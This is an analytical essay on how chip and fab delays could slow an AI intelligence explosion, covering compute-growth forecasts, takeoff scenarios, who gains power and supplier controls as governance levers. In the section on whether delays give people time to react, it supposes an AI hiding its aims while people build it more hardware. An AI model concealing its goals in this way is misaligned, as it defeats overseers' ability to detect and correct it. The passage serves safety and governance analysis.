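The group's model still leaves out AI doing hardware research. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. By takeoff he means the time from an automated coder to an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. To account for hardware research, he gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months, in case the model had missed some bottleneck. Hardware research makes the biggest difference to slow takeoffs, because a six-month takeoff is over before any chip designed during it leaves the factory.

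### Physical capacity as a cap

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the software side with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χa / σ

Here, *a* measures how much research productivity rises as AI improves, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a bigger one if R is above one, while the effect fades if R is below one.

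Adding compute makes research faster in this model but doesn't necessarily change R. When research is very productive, the growth rate of a small improvement approaches

ln R / τ

where τ is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. If R is 2, the improvement can double only once every τ. That would be every three months if the delay is the training of a new model, and every two years if it is the arrival of a new chip design in large numbers.

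Burtsev treats hardware as a cap on which AI systems anyone can run. In his illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad human-level ability. He sets the growth of physical compute at 0.25 per year. As a continuous rate, this is about 28% a year (e^0.25 ≈ 1.28), and a hundredfold increase takes

ln 100 / 0.25 ≈ 18 years

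If 0.25 means 25% a year instead, it takes nearly 21 years. Either way, the illustration is far slower than the real growth of compute. At 3.3 times a year, the average since 2022 according to Epoch AI, a hundredfold increase takes

ln 100 / ln 3.3 ≈ 3.9 years

The result also depends on headroom, the compute available when the AGI software is ready, divided by the compute AGI needs. The table shows how long hardware would take to reach the level needed for superintelligence once the software is ready. Burtsev uses headrooms of 8, 2 and 0.75.

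| Headroom | Further growth needed | At 28% a year | At 2.5 times a year | At 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5× | 10 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 50× | 16 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 100× | 18 years | 5.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.75 | 133× | 20 years | 5.3 years | 4.1 years |

In the scenario Burtsev combines with this cap, software alone takes nearly 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. If compute grew at its real rate, there would be enough of it well before the software was ready. In his fastest scenario, software takes about five months. Waiting for hardware would then stretch the transition to two or three years even with a headroom of 8, and avoiding any delay would take a headroom of about 60. The hundredfold requirement is invented, and better algorithms could make the real one much smaller. But for any given requirement, the faster software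 improves, the larger the share of the total time spent waiting for hardware.

### Do longer waits slow the growth of compute?

These calculations assume that compute keeps growing at roughly its recent rate. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this growth would soon slow, because investors wait for the returns from one expansion before paying for the next, and each expansion takes longer than the last.

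Suppose each step multiplies compute by ten. Compute then grows 3.2-fold a year if a step takes two years, 2.2-fold if it takes three, and 1.8-fold if it takes four.

Slower growth in compute would probably slow progress in AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured the length of the tasks that two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, could complete. In both families, task length increased with training compute in the same regular way.

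Epoch AI acknowledged weak points in its argument. A laboratory could keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by taking compute from other uses, and investors who could better predict the returns wouldn't need to wait for them. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic and forecasts that compute, investment and energy use will likely keep growing exponentially until 2030.

The slowdown hadn't clearly arrived by late 2026. OpenAI's spending was growing faster in 2026 than when Epoch AI made the argument. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies were also starting new projects before the previous ones had paid off, contrary to the argument's assumption. Chip sales did grow more slowly than in 2023, when they rose about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically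 significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Hardware delays will be harder to avoid once a laboratory's investment reaches the scale at which Epoch AI expects new fabs to become the main constraint. Fully automated AI research might convince investors to pay for the whole expansion at once, but they would still have to wait for the fabs to be built.

### Odds and scenarios

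Forethought estimates how likely progress is to keep accelerating once AI does all the relevant work. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out regulation and war.

| Loops at work | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
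| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% | 23 orders of magnitude |

The software loop gets even odds because Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of performance per doubling of research (range 0.4 to 3.6), only slightly above the threshold of one. Chip technology by itself gets about 65% because past returns to hardware research were much higher. The odds rise down the table because each extra loop adds to the feedback.

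Davidson's later estimate of 10 to 40% for a software explosion is compatible with Forethought's 50%, because he was estimating the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year, while Forethought's figure requires only that progress speeds up.

How much software can improve is especially uncertain. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ operations to train, while a human learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore cut the computation needed for training by five orders of magnitude, and Forethought guesses that another seven are possible.

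Acceleration could be likely and still start slowly. In Forethought's gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to start an explosion, which begins only when AI and robots also expand chip production. Progress is at first no faster than it was in 2020–2024, and only much later does effective compute double in months or less. On the calendar above, the new factories would barely begin to have an effect before 2030.

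The bumpy scenario starts with a burst of software progress that slows after a gain of about 1,000 times. The chip loops then take over slowly and eventually become extremely fast. If the burst lasted six months, AI-designed chips would still be about a year and a half away from arriving in large numbers. The world's compute would grow about fourfold in the meantime, so progress would slow but not stop.

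Forethought also describes a rapid scenario, in which software improves at least a million-fold within months and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before progress slows. This scenario requires the most from the AI, which would have to speed up fabs, packaging plants and construction sites within months, even though many of the changes would need new machines or test wafers.

One contributor to the discussion of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, who admits to not having studied chips in detail, does not expect them to be the slow part of an industrial expansion. The contributor argues that chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that the industry can make up for long delays by building more capacity. Extra capacity helps in an economy that has been growing for years, but it can't shorten the initial delay, because the extra fabs take just as long to build.

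### Would the delays give people time to react?

In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, people would have a year or more between AI that can do all AI research and AI that is far beyond human ability. They could use that time to test their existing systems, check whether those systems were deceiving anyone, and train safer ones, and governments could negotiate. People would also know roughly when the danger would grow, because a surge in chip supply is visible in fabs and construction sites long before the chips run.

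Hardware delays help only if the AI that already exists isn't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI alone may have enough compute to do the work of 20 million researchers. Dean expected the leading company at the end of 2027 to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, made a similar point in the discussion under *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He agreed that Davidson's model probably overestimates how fast AI would change the chip industry. But he thought a software explosion would be dangerous enough, because the danger depends on how smart the AIs are and whether their goals match ours, "not how many robot bodies they control."

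An AI running on existing chips would still need people to keep it operating, but it might hide its aims while they built more hardware for it. If it did, a year and a half without visible problems would make people more confident even though they were no safer.

People might also not notice when an AI research system crosses the threshold of R = 1, because in Burtsev's model a system that has just crossed it looks much like one that is merely improving quickly. In one of his scenarios, R rises modestly above one and falls back well before AGI arrives, yet AGI comes after 13 years instead of 24. A company that waited for an obvious surge would have missed the change. Burtsev suggests measuring whether each improvement in AI's research ability makes the next one easier to produce.

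A hardware delay helps with safety only if software progress stalls while AI can still be contained and corrected. In that case, two years is a lot of time for safety research, especially with millions of AI researchers to help.

### Who would gain power

A software explosion would favour whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms when it begins. Forethought thinks it would probably happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company.

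No company had a decisive lead in hardware at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI used amounts too close to rank with confidence. The leading American companies' AI systems were also within two months of each other, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But if software progress became eight times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 16 months of ordinary progress, enough to make algorithms about four times as efficient. A long wait for chips would give the other companies time to catch up.

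OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all of their hardware. The companies they rent from, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, could in principle refuse to host an intelligence explosion in their data centres, or demand a share of what it produced.

If progress needed better chips, TSMC, ASML, the memory makers and their governments would gain influence too. A full-stack explosion would spread influence further, to countries that can build factories and power plants quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, which Forethought names. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China would therefore start a software explosion far behind, but a slower explosion would give its industry time to affect the outcome.

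Spreading power more widely has its own risks. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries might have an advantage in a full-stack explosion because they can push through construction more easily. A race among several countries could also make each less willing to stop for safety tests. However, a company with a very persuasive or profitable AI might get its suppliers to cooperate without giving up much control.

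### Suppliers as points of control

Because so few companies can make advanced chips, governments could try to control an intelligence explosion through them. Fabs are large, expensive and hard to hide, and no one can replace ASML quickly. Restricting what these suppliers sell would directly limit the chip-technology and chip-production loops.

Such limits would be slow to take effect. If every fab stopped starting AI wafers tomorrow, chips already in production would keep arriving for seven to ten months. At the recent rate of growth, the number of running accelerators would roughly double before it levelled off. Cutting off the supply of new EUV machines would take even longer to have an effect, because chipmakers would keep using the ones they have. Neither measure would remove chips already in data centres, but the few companies that own most of the world's AI compute could switch theirs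 off the same day.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, combines both approaches in *AI 2040*, a plan it published in July 2026. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to slow down superintelligence, not to prevent it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries would verify each other's compliance and use the time to make AI safe and spread its benefits.

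Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes an agreement under which governments would limit how quickly companies could add compute and robots, auction permits for them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Governments would also place or build large data centres so that the other side could disable or destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Otherwise a country could sign, collect chips for several years, and then break the agreement with a large advantage.

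The plan is difficult because algorithms are much easier to hide than fabs. A limit on new chips would make better software more valuable, and a company could develop it on machines it already owned. The limit would also favour the countries and companies that had the most chips when it began, so the others might refuse to sign. Inspectors would have to know what existing data centres were doing as well as how many chips were entering them.

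Supplier controls are therefore better suited to a gradual or bumpy explosion, which needs new chips to continue, than to a rapid one, which could be over before chips already in production reach a data centre.
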